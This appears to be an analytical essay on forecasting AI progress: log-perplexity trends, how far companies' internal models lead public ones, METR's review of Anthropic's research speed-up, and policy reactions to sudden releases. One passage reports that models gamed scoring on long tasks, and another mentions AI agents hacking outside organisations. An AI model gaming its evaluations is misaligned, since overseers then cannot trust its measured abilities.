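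He also thinks that AI could soon do for pretraining research what it has done for mathematics, with many advances coming in quick succession, possibly as early as 2027. Research on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He therefore wants AI companies to agree on how to test models in the next range before anyone uses them. He also wants them to accept common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, that nobody crosses until the tools for understanding and monitoring AI reach some concrete milestone. He proposed no value or date for the first limit, as the payments and technology news site PYMNTS pointed out.

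Pachocki's account closely fits five rows of a table, but that fit should be treated with some caution. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results came after the upgrade but doubts that the lower score necessarily caused them. Data, post-training, tools and computing power all improved over the same years, so almost any measure that moved steadily in one direction would correlate with new abilities. To show that the score itself matters, OpenAI would have to compare models with different scores but the same post-training. It has not published such a comparison.

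### The flat years and the drop

Raschka has long argued that pretraining never stopped improving, and he thinks OpenAI's chart proves him right. He is also struck by how well the score still tracks how good the models seem in practice. The match is good at the two ends of the chart but much weaker in the middle. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differ little in log-perplexity. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same as each other. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

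Pachocki admits that log-perplexity cannot capture this kind of progress. Reasoning in writing makes a model far more capable without making its base model any better at predicting the next token, so a company can make one of the biggest advances of the decade with no change in log-perplexity.

nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models drove the change, but someone watching only OpenAI's pretraining would not have seen it coming.

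Compute would have been an even worse guide in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that year that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the newer and more capable model. If OpenAI had published both totals in advance, a reader who believed that more compute means more ability would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the more capable model and prepared less for GPT-5.

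Then pretraining improved quickly. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out its newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The LessWrong user gw thinks mostly public facts can explain the kink (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power it couldn't use well before. gw doesn't claim this is certainly true, but thinks any more exciting explanation has to beat it.

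Pachocki similarly attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to AI doing the work, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. By contrast, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out additional computing power as the source of faster progress at Anthropic, so the company's compute figures alone would not have revealed that speed-up.

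If gw is right, this is the strongest argument for publishing the scale of training runs. Someone who knew that OpenAI's base models had barely grown for two years, and could see from chip sales and data centres that its computing power had grown a great deal, would have had good reason to expect a big improvement once the company got a large run to work. But gw made the argument in hindsight, and it doesn't cover mathematics or hacking.

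### A forecaster in 2023

A capable analyst with OpenAI's data in late March 2023 would have known that log-perplexity was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. She would have wanted to know when OpenAI would reach 0.76 and what a model at that level would be able to do.

To estimate the timing, she can do little more than draw a line through two points. If she dates GPT-3.5 from the release of ChatGPT, the score fell by 0.08 in three and a half months, and she should expect 0.76 around the end of September 2023. But the GPT-3.5 models were available before ChatGPT, and if she puts a full year between the two points, she gets early 2025. The slower trend that Cotra and Denain later measured would have given about the start of 2030. OpenAI reached that score in 2026. All of these estimates are defensible, yet the earliest and latest are more than six years apart.

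Knowing the compute would have helped her with the timing. A forecast based on a line through dates depends on OpenAI scaling up at a steady rate, which it did not do. If OpenAI had reported the size of each large run as it began, she could have revised her forecast every time. Raschka would like to see the chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates, and from that she could have estimated the scaling law herself.

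She would have much more trouble predicting the abilities. From her two points, she knows that 0.99 goes with fluent conversation and 0.91 with useful reasoning. She can reasonably guess that a model which predicts code better will write better code, and may therefore be better at finding flaws in code, so a careful analyst would have put cyberattacks on her list. But she would have listed twenty other things too, with no way to say which would arrive at 0.8 and which at 0.6. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the companies, commented on OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where, and Pachocki's own post largely supports him.

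She could have justifiably told a minister that a model near 0.76, if one came, would probably be at least as big a change from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, and people who used both could feel the difference. The step from GPT-4 to 0.76 is 0.15, nearly twice as large. Even this claim assumes that equal steps matter equally, and Pachocki expects smaller steps to matter more as scores approach the floor.

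*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) used a loss curve to forecast a specific ability, using Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach. This method estimates how long a model could keep writing before an ideal judge could tell its text from a human's. If the model's loss is δ above the lowest possible, the judge gains δ of evidence per token on average, so she needs about ln(100)/δ, or 4.6/δ, tokens to be 100 to 1 sure. She could identify a model with δ = 0.01 after about 460 tokens. To pass for human over a 10,000-token scientific paper, a model would need a δ about 22 times smaller.

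Under the scaling law, with the invented b of 0.1 from earlier, cutting the distance to the floor by a factor of 22 takes 22^10 times as much compute, or more than ten trillion times. Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to produce human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's GDP. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models were producing results on open problems in mathematics.

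The forecast was about something slightly different, since a model can prove a theorem without writing a paper that would fool a perfect judge. The method may also be a sound way to find an upper limit, because being indistinguishable from a scientist is a much stricter standard than being useful to one. But someone who reads even a correct curve as a forecast of practical abilities can be badly wrong. A government that had relied on the estimate in January 2024 would have seen no reason to hurry.

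### Objections to the measure

Several people who welcomed OpenAI's post had doubts about the numbers in it, and some of the doubts affect the forecasts above.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A few unusual files could shift the scores on a small test set, but they would have to favour the newer models repeatedly to produce the steep fall of 2026.

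Mowshowitz reports a more specific worry, that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900. If two models predict the whole file equally well, each with a total error of 910, the older model scores 0.91 per token and the newer one 1.01. The newer model looks worse because the same error is averaged over fewer, harder guesses. If something like this happened in OpenAI's data, part of the flat stretch is an artifact of the change, pretraining was improving all along, and the acceleration is smaller than sevenfold. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

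Developers can correct for differences between tokenizers by dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer, and reporting bits per byte. Taylor and McCoy propose another correction.

Different test sets are a harder problem. A company that trains on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code, so Anthropic's score on its own test set would be a poor basis for comparing it with OpenAI. Microsoft could compare directly because OpenAI let it run MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, where the model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the numbers were directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. He called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and expects companies in general to need bits per byte and other test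 sets.

Microsoft's figure also shows a problem with using such scores as limits. Base models with similar scores have turned into finished models of very different ability. MAI-2 Base's score of 0.819 is therefore not a sign of safety, even though by Pachocki's table the model has not reached the range of dangerous cyber skills.

Mowshowitz argues that the comparison problem matters less at first than people think, because one company's scores on one test over time are enough to show whether that company is speeding up, even if nobody can compare them with a rival's. This seems right for warning purposes. Comparability becomes essential only when governments or companies want to enforce a common limit, because a company could then choose the test set or tokenizer that gives it the most favorable score.

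Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 49% and one wrong token 51% has a log-perplexity of 0.71, yet its first choice is always wrong. Another model that gives the correct token 40% and spreads the rest thinly always has the right first choice, but it scores a worse 0.92. Real models do not behave this neatly, and on a large and varied test set lower error has gone with better performance often enough that companies still use the measure every day. Still, the example shows that a forecaster cannot assume models with equal scores have equal abilities, which was already clear from GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

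OpenAI does not know where the floor is, so Pachocki has no answer to this problem. In the invented scaling law, the first two values, 1.000 and 0.918, fit a floor of 0.60 or 0.80 equally well. If the floor is 0.80, a thousand times the compute lowers the error to 0.841 instead of 0.800, and no amount of compute lowers it to 0.76. Training more models narrows the possibilities, since each new lowest error rules out any floor above it, but it cannot show how much further the error can fall. Pachocki expects progress on the chart to slow near the floor while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence, so a reader could mistake the approach of the largest changes for a slowdown.

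### What a published figure would warn of

Companies could publish the scale of a training run when it begins, months before anyone can test the result. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. A company that announced the compute on the first day would give at least that much more notice than one that waited for test results, even if it released the model as soon as training ended. The company may also know more than the compute figure by then. OpenAI, for example, could have published its early forecast of GPT-4's final error instead of the FLOP count. The forecast would have told outsiders more, because it reflects the recipe as well as the compute, and it would have disclosed less about how to build the model. Pachocki acknowledges, however, that rivals do learn where OpenAI stands from such numbers.

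A government could tell from a number like that that a jump in abilities is likely. In OpenAI's record, every large fall in log-perplexity has come with abilities that earlier models lacked, and a government with early word of the next one could book testers, secure access to the model and put people on call. Early word would help hospitals and banks much less. A bank cannot replace a system just because a model is predicted to score 0.70, and it would not know whether to worry about its software, its customers' passwords or its staff's jobs until someone had tested the model and reported what it could do.

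The absence of a reported large run would not have ruled out a jump in abilities either, since log-perplexity barely changed when reasoning models arrived. Published scale would have given people fair warning that something large was coming in 2026 but no warning in 2024. To cover both cases, a company would also have to report the finished model's abilities, which it can do only after post-training, when the model may already be in use inside the company.

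## How far ahead of the public are the companies' own models?

How far ahead a company is depends on which dates one compares. It might have a model with a new ability in July, tell people about it in August and let them use it in November, or never. The lead can be measured from the end of training, from when staff first use the model, or from when the model first produces a notable result. The internal–public gap ends when outsiders learn of the ability, and the wait for access ends when they can use it. Judging by GPT-3 and ChatGPT, most people pay attention only once they have access.

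### Dated cases

The table lists models for which the start and end of the gap are known at least roughly. METR gave only the month in which training ended for Anthropic's models, so those gaps are ranges, counted from the earliest and latest possible day.

| Model | Where the gap starts | When outsiders learned of it | Internal–public gap | Access for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | 14 March 2023, with a hint on 7 February | About seven months | The same day |
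| OpenAI's olympiad model | First result, mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Days | OpenAI said not for several months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Two to six weeks | None by 5 November |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | End of training, August–September 2026 | 5 November 2026 at the latest | Five to 14 weeks | None by 5 November |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | End of training, September–October 2026 | 5 November 2026 at the latest | One to nine weeks | None by 5 November |

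School students sat the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The company also said it did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The announcement came within days of the result, but OpenAI must have been training the model for some time before that, and nobody outside the company knew.

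Anthropic disclosed Model 2 itself, in a 186-page risk report published on 14 August. The company said the model was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model it had announced until then (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The public learned of Models 3 and 4 from METR's report on 5 November, unless Anthropic had already mentioned them somewhere less prominent.

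Few companies say when their staff started using a model. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview, some weeks before its release. For other companies' models, the end of training is probably the closest available date, though staff may try out a model before then.

METR's list of Anthropic models also includes one labelled "Unreleased 2022". By one count, the public has now waited four years for it, but this doesn't matter because anyone can use far better models today. A long wait is worrying only if no comparable model is publicly available.

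Press reports add little to the table. Axios's report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased models, for instance, rests on unnamed sources.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has estimated that the companies' own models are three to nine months ahead of the public's. GPT-4 fits that range. The 2025 and 2026 cases mostly fall short of it if the gap is measured to a model's announcement, but they fit better if it is measured to public access. Model 2, for example, had been finished for between three and four months on 5 November, and customers still couldn't use it. His estimate therefore looks about right for the public's wait to use a model, but rather long for its current wait to hear about one.

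The short gap for Model 2 was partly luck. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August edition covered events only up to 15 July. A model that Anthropic finished just after that date would not have appeared until the next edition, between mid-November and mid-February. Unless the company announced it some other way, outsiders would have learned of it four to seven months after it was finished, which is within Kokotajlo's range.

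### How much better the internal models are

A gap in months doesn't show how much hidden and public models differ. METR has tried to compare them directly using time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's figures for mid-February to mid-March 2026:

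| | Best public models | Companies' internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | Probably 16 hours or more |
| 80% horizon | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to one of 3 to 4 hours takes 1 to 1.4 doublings. The internal models were therefore four to six months ahead if the horizon doubles every four months, or three to four months ahead if it doubles every three. The 50% figures give a smaller lead of 0.4 of a doubling, or a little over a month, but this is a minimum because 16 hours is only a lower limit.

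These estimates are rough. The range for public models at 50% includes 16 hours, so that row is compatible with no lead. METR also found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. That inflates the longest horizons, which matter most for the strongest models. The 80% row is better evidence, and it agrees reasonably well with Kokotajlo.

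A lead of the same number of months can also hide a larger gap in capability than it used to. Anthropic scores its models with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, called AECI. By its spring 2026 figures, its models were gaining about 15.5 points a year before they sped up, so a three-month lead was about four points. At 1.9 times that rate, METR's estimate for the past year, the same lead is about seven points. The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks like roughly eight points on Anthropic's chart, so a company that keeps a model back for three months now withholds nearly as large a gain as that announcement revealed.

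### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's estimate comes from the best access outsiders have had to a company's unreleased models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German reprint of the report, they wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research, because a large speedup could make extreme and dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

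Anthropic gave METR's evaluators benchmark scores for its internal models, with sample tasks and the amount the models spent on them. It also provided figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, forecasts of a future model's results, and counts of staff and code. The evaluators interviewed about 15 key employees, within a scope agreed beforehand that excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, notes that two Anthropic researchers worked closely with the evaluators throughout, collecting data and commenting on the analysis. This probably made the work better informed, but it also let the people METR was studying help shape it.

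The main measurement was how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models were growing. Since October 2025 the scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was similar but less precise. Most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

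METR was confident that growth in training compute had not picked up enough to explain the speed-up.

METR attributed most of the speed-up to the company's heavy use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate as around 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken at face value, this means that AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, out of a total increase to 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom contributes entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

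Staff put their productivity gain at 12 times, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, while the company moved only twice as fast. The staff polls are weak evidence, but both numbers could be right. Suppose that half of a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 of the original time, so it finishes about 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows how a large gain for individuals can become a modest gain for the company.

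METR listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Factors other than AI may also explain more of the speedup. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, automating more of the research could speed it up again, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model matters in practice. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they were not confident in this and had changed their minds several times about what the bottlenecks were.

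Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and they did depend on it. Even the evidence the evaluators saw in full could be interpreted in several ways, and both they and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to make sense of it as a whole.

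There are still good reasons to take the result seriously. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and would probably have reported a smaller one if they had set out to confirm what they already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

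### Why the public models looked different

Anthropic had already estimated its own acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

The move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, as METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. More importantly, the internal models' scores kept rising too steeply for Mythos Preview to have been a single jump in otherwise steady progress. People could still believe it was when they had only the released models' scores.

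With few models, a single jump and a lasting speed-up are very hard to tell apart. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted two straight lines to its models' scores and tried different places for the bend. If the line bent at Opus 4.5, growth had sped up 1.9 times, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it bent at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth had sped up 4.3 times, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. Only scores from later models can settle whether growth sped up or jumped once. Anthropic had some of those scores by July, but outsiders did not get them until autumn.

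A constant delay does not hide a speed-up for long. Suppose every model reaches the public exactly four months after the company finishes it. The public then sees the same curve four months late, and a doubling of speed in October shows up in February. The picture goes wrong for longer if the delay itself is growing. In symbols,

public rate = internal rate × (1 − g)

where g is the number of months by which the delay grows each month. If progress inside the company doubles while the delay grows by half a month every month, the public rate is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and outsiders see no change at all. After a year, though, the company would be holding models back for six months longer than at the start. Nothing in Anthropic's record suggests a change that large. Model 2 had been waiting for three to four months in November, and Mythos Preview had spent only weeks in internal use before its announcement,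 so the delay probably did grow, but not by enough to conceal a doubling. This fits the fact that Anthropic's own estimates in the autumn already showed a speed-up.

Released models can also be misleading. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 but kept Models 2, 3 and 4 internal. A chart of releases therefore mixes a company's best models with those it chose to sell, and a series of moderate releases can look like steady progress.

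A company can also do more with a released model than its customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The figure is a guess, and most of the extra compute probably goes to running many copies at once rather than making each one smarter. Still, outsiders can't learn what a company can do with a model from the model's test scores, or even by using it themselves.

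### What Anthropic told the public in August

Before METR's report appeared, outsiders got most of their information from Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

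The risk report's age does not fully excuse this. It covered events only until 15 July, and Anthropic finished two more models afterwards, so a later report would show a higher figure. But METR's criticism was about the acceleration already under way at the time. The two also measured slightly different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with past progress. A company could report the first honestly and still lead readers to underestimate the second. Redactions prevented METR from giving a more detailed estimate, so nobody outside can say how large the understatement was.

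METR published its review of that part of the risk report on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report came out. Until then, people trying to judge how fast Anthropic was moving had a somewhat too reassuring report and no independent review of it. Anthropic finished at least one more model during those 12 weeks.

Mowshowitz is less sympathetic to people who were surprised. He points out that insiders had been saying publicly that timelines were short, and that readers could have reached a similar conclusion by extending the trend in Anthropic's published figures on how much research its models lead. The information was available in some form, but a company preparing to sell shares has an interest in saying that its technology is improving fast, so many readers will reasonably discount what it says. They had more reason to believe METR's confirmation. A warning that people have good reason to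 doubt gives them less useful notice than its date suggests.

### Ord's argument about unseen progress

In early 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argued that AI companies could keep improving their best models without outsiders noticing, so that the debate about AI policy would not change until an abrupt release. The paper came out soon after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and after press reports, based on unnamed employees, that much larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains.

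Reasoning models perform better with more inference, the compute a model uses to answer a question. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that each tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference would then perform like one pretrained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10²⁷. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator who looked only at training compute could miss a very capable system. Ord accepts that many methods stop producing gains beyond a certain amount of inference, though he thought companies were quickly finding better ones.

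Companies can use the inference to serve customers, or they can keep it inside and use it for training. The second option worries him more, and he explains it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It began with a network that took a position and gave a probability for each move and for winning. Two copies of the program then played 25,000 games against each other, running the network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. Searching made the play much stronger but also much slower. The researchers then trained the network to predict directly the moves found by searching, which gave it much of the extra strength at the original speed. They repeated this process many times, each time starting with the improved network.

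A language-model company could try the same thing by letting a reasoning model work on problems for a very long time, then training its successor to give the resulting answers immediately. Mathematics and programming suit this best because a computer can check the answers. The company could do this without customers or a release, and could start each round as soon as the last one ends. Ord thought this might produce explosive growth but called the overall effects ambiguous, because companies might instead use inference to make better training data and return to larger pretraining runs.

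The events of 2026 support part of the argument. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. Training compute did not explain the speed-up, which was not clearly visible in the released models. The public does not know whether Anthropic was using anything like the method Ord describes, because the company redacted the cause of the speed-up.

The claim that policy debate would stand still has held up less well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down on 12 September, while his company had at least one stronger model that it had not released. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report then led many people to expect faster progress. Neither the call nor the change in expectations depended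 on customers getting a new model. The debate had other causes too, because several incidents earlier in the year, in which AI agents hacked into outside organisations, had already put AI risk in the news.

Ord's paper also gives a reason to be less worried. If the first AI systems as good as human experts need vast amounts of inference, they will be expensive to run, perhaps more expensive than the people they could replace. Researchers could then have time to study such a system and show it to world leaders before it has much effect on the economy. Anthropic's models are in roughly that position, but METR could assess them only because the company invited it. METR's assessment covers no other company, and a developer that invited no outside assessors and published no risk reports could still behave as Ord feared.

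### What AI researchers expected

Some of the people building these models expected companies to keep the best ones for themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that can do AI research. Eleven of them worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and most of the rest were academics. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about deployment, ten expected companies to keep models with that ability internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company, the government or the version of the model.

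The most common reason for keeping a model internal, given in 12 of the interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned compute, since chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments. One researcher thought that $100,000 of computing might replace research work worth $1,000,000 in salaries. Six brought up security, including the risk that others would copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

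Those who expected public release mostly gave financial reasons. AI companies need to raise billions of dollars every year, and investors want to see growing revenue. One interviewee, a startup founder, said that "holding a model back is expensive". Seven researchers thought governments might stop a company from keeping such a model to itself. Participants who spoke of internal use generally meant keeping a model from customers, not necessarily from governments, so some may have imagined officials knowing more than the public.

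Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, which is a weak basis for percentages. Many were recruited because they had written about self-improving AI or because another participant recommended them, so they probably took the idea more seriously than the average researcher. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories, with the option of marking an answer as unsure. The paper's abstract also gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly kept for internal use. The figures probably differ because of wording, since a person can expect companies to keep more back without expecting them to release nothing.

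Events at Anthropic in 2026 look most like the answer of the six who said it would depend. One researcher had described a company training a large model, keeping it, and selling cheaper models trained from it. Anthropic sold weaker models while it kept stronger ones, although nothing public shows that it trained the weaker ones from the stronger ones. It also kept publishing, so its customers could read about Model 2 even though they could not use it.

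Companies have reasons to talk about models they have not released. An olympiad gold medal, for example, is good publicity and gives rivals little help in building the model that won it. Some of the researchers expected news to get out through staff leaks and a culture of boasting about capabilities, and the olympiad announcement supports that expectation. In 2026 OpenAI also published mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Outsiders may hear about abilities like these within days or weeks, even if they wait months to use the model.

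A company gains little from announcing that its new model is good at hacking banks, or that its research has sped up more than its own safety plans assumed, yet these are the developments other people most need time to prepare for. Anthropic did publish the existence of Model 2 and a long discussion of its risks, which is more than it had to do. But METR found that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which outsiders had no other way to check.

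## Do sudden releases lead to panicked policy?

The reactions to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview give only limited support to the idea that sudden releases lead to panicked policy. Governments usually learn what a company's newest model can do when the company decides to tell them. Critics of secrecy say this makes for bad policy, because officials who learn of an ability when the public does have to act before they understand it, and then ban things they later have to allow again. But only one of the main reactions in 2023 was clearly a panic, and the most abrupt measure of 2026 came after more than two months of public warning.

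### What counts as a panicked reaction

People tend to call any quick decision they dislike a panic, so the word needs a definition that some quick decisions would fail to meet. Suppose a measure is a panicked reaction if it meets all of these conditions:

- An authority adopts it within eight weeks of the event that prompted it.
- The authority has little evidence of harm when it acts, such as a few anecdotes or a single test result.
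- The authority later reverses or softens it.

Without the last condition, the definition would also cover many sensible emergency decisions. But reversal is an imperfect sign of error. An authority may lift a ban because it worked, and a foolish rule can survive for decades because nobody gets round to repealing it. So even when a measure meets all the conditions, it still matters why it ended.

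Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, argued that research on policy success and failure had overlooked policies that were too much or came too soon. He drew on a well-established finding in psychology that many people are overconfident and trust their intuitions too much. He sorted overreactions into four types, by whether a good or a bad event set them off and whether policymakers overestimated the information they had or judged it accurately. Earlier notice improves the information officials have, so it is a less obvious remedy for the two types in which they judged that information accurately.

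Politicians also sometimes overreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters, as Maor describes in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2021). A minister who wants to look decisive may know that a ban goes too far, and six months' notice of a release would not stop him from imposing the ban.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their policy field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and these groups often worked hard to either widen or contain the issue. By the usual definition, a focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm may follow, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time.

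Secrecy before a release makes the last of these features more likely, because officials have no time to form a view before parents and journalists ask for one. ChatGPT fits the rest of the definition less well, because nobody died and its effects were spread across the schools and offices that used it.

### Reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4

| Measure | Date | Time since release | Outcome | Did it last? |
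|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's schools block ChatGPT | Early January 2023 | Five weeks after ChatGPT | The schools chancellor dropped the ban on 18 May 2023 | No |
| Open letter asks companies to pause training | 22 March 2023 | Eight days after GPT-4 | No major company announced a pause | It never took effect |
| Italy's data protection authority restricts ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 17 weeks after ChatGPT, 16 days after GPT-4 | ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023 after OpenAI made changes | The block did not, but the changes did |
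| China publishes draft rules for generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 19 weeks after ChatGPT, four weeks after GPT-4 | Softer final rules took effect on 15 August 2023 | Yes, in a softer form |
| European Parliament adds foundation models to the AI Act | 14 June 2023 | 28 weeks after ChatGPT | The EU agreed a revised version in December 2023, which began to apply in August 2025 | Yes, in a revised form |

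New York City's school ban on ChatGPT meets every condition for panicked policy. The city's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks because it worried about pupils' learning and the accuracy of the answers. It had no studies of either, since ChatGPT had been out for only five weeks. Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their phones or at home, so the ban most affected those who could do neither. Schools could ask for an exemption to teach about AI. When the chancellor, David Banks, ended the ban in May, he called the initial fear knee-jerk and promised teachers resources and examples.

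Announcing the chatbot in advance probably would not have prevented the ban, because even OpenAI expected little of it. A term's notice with free access for teachers might well have, since the department took four and a half months to work out its policy once its staff could use the chatbot. The ban did little damage and was easy to reverse.

Italy's data protection authority had specific legal complaints, although it also acted fast and service resumed 29 days later. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not tell them about it, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a data leak on 20 March that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored access after it had published more about how it used personal data, given Europeans a form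 to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check for Italian users. The authority kept its investigation open for more than a year afterwards.

The Italian order was hasty, but the authority got much of what it asked for, so it is a poor example of panic. It was also the only reaction of 2023 in which training secrecy was part of the complaint. Knowing GPT-4's exam results in advance would have made no difference to the authority. A public account of what personal data OpenAI used, and on what legal basis, might have made the order unnecessary or led the authority to issue it a year earlier.

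The open letter was a request by private people, so no authority could reverse it. It asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the letter. The institute had been working on AI risk for years, so in Birkland's terms it was an interest group using a focusing event to draw wider attention to its issue.

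Secrecy did affect the letter. The signatories asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, but they had to set its limit at "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not said how much compute GPT-4 took, so no inspector could have enforced that limit. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If he had said so in March, the signatories would have had less reason to demand an immediate stop, although they were worried about other companies too.

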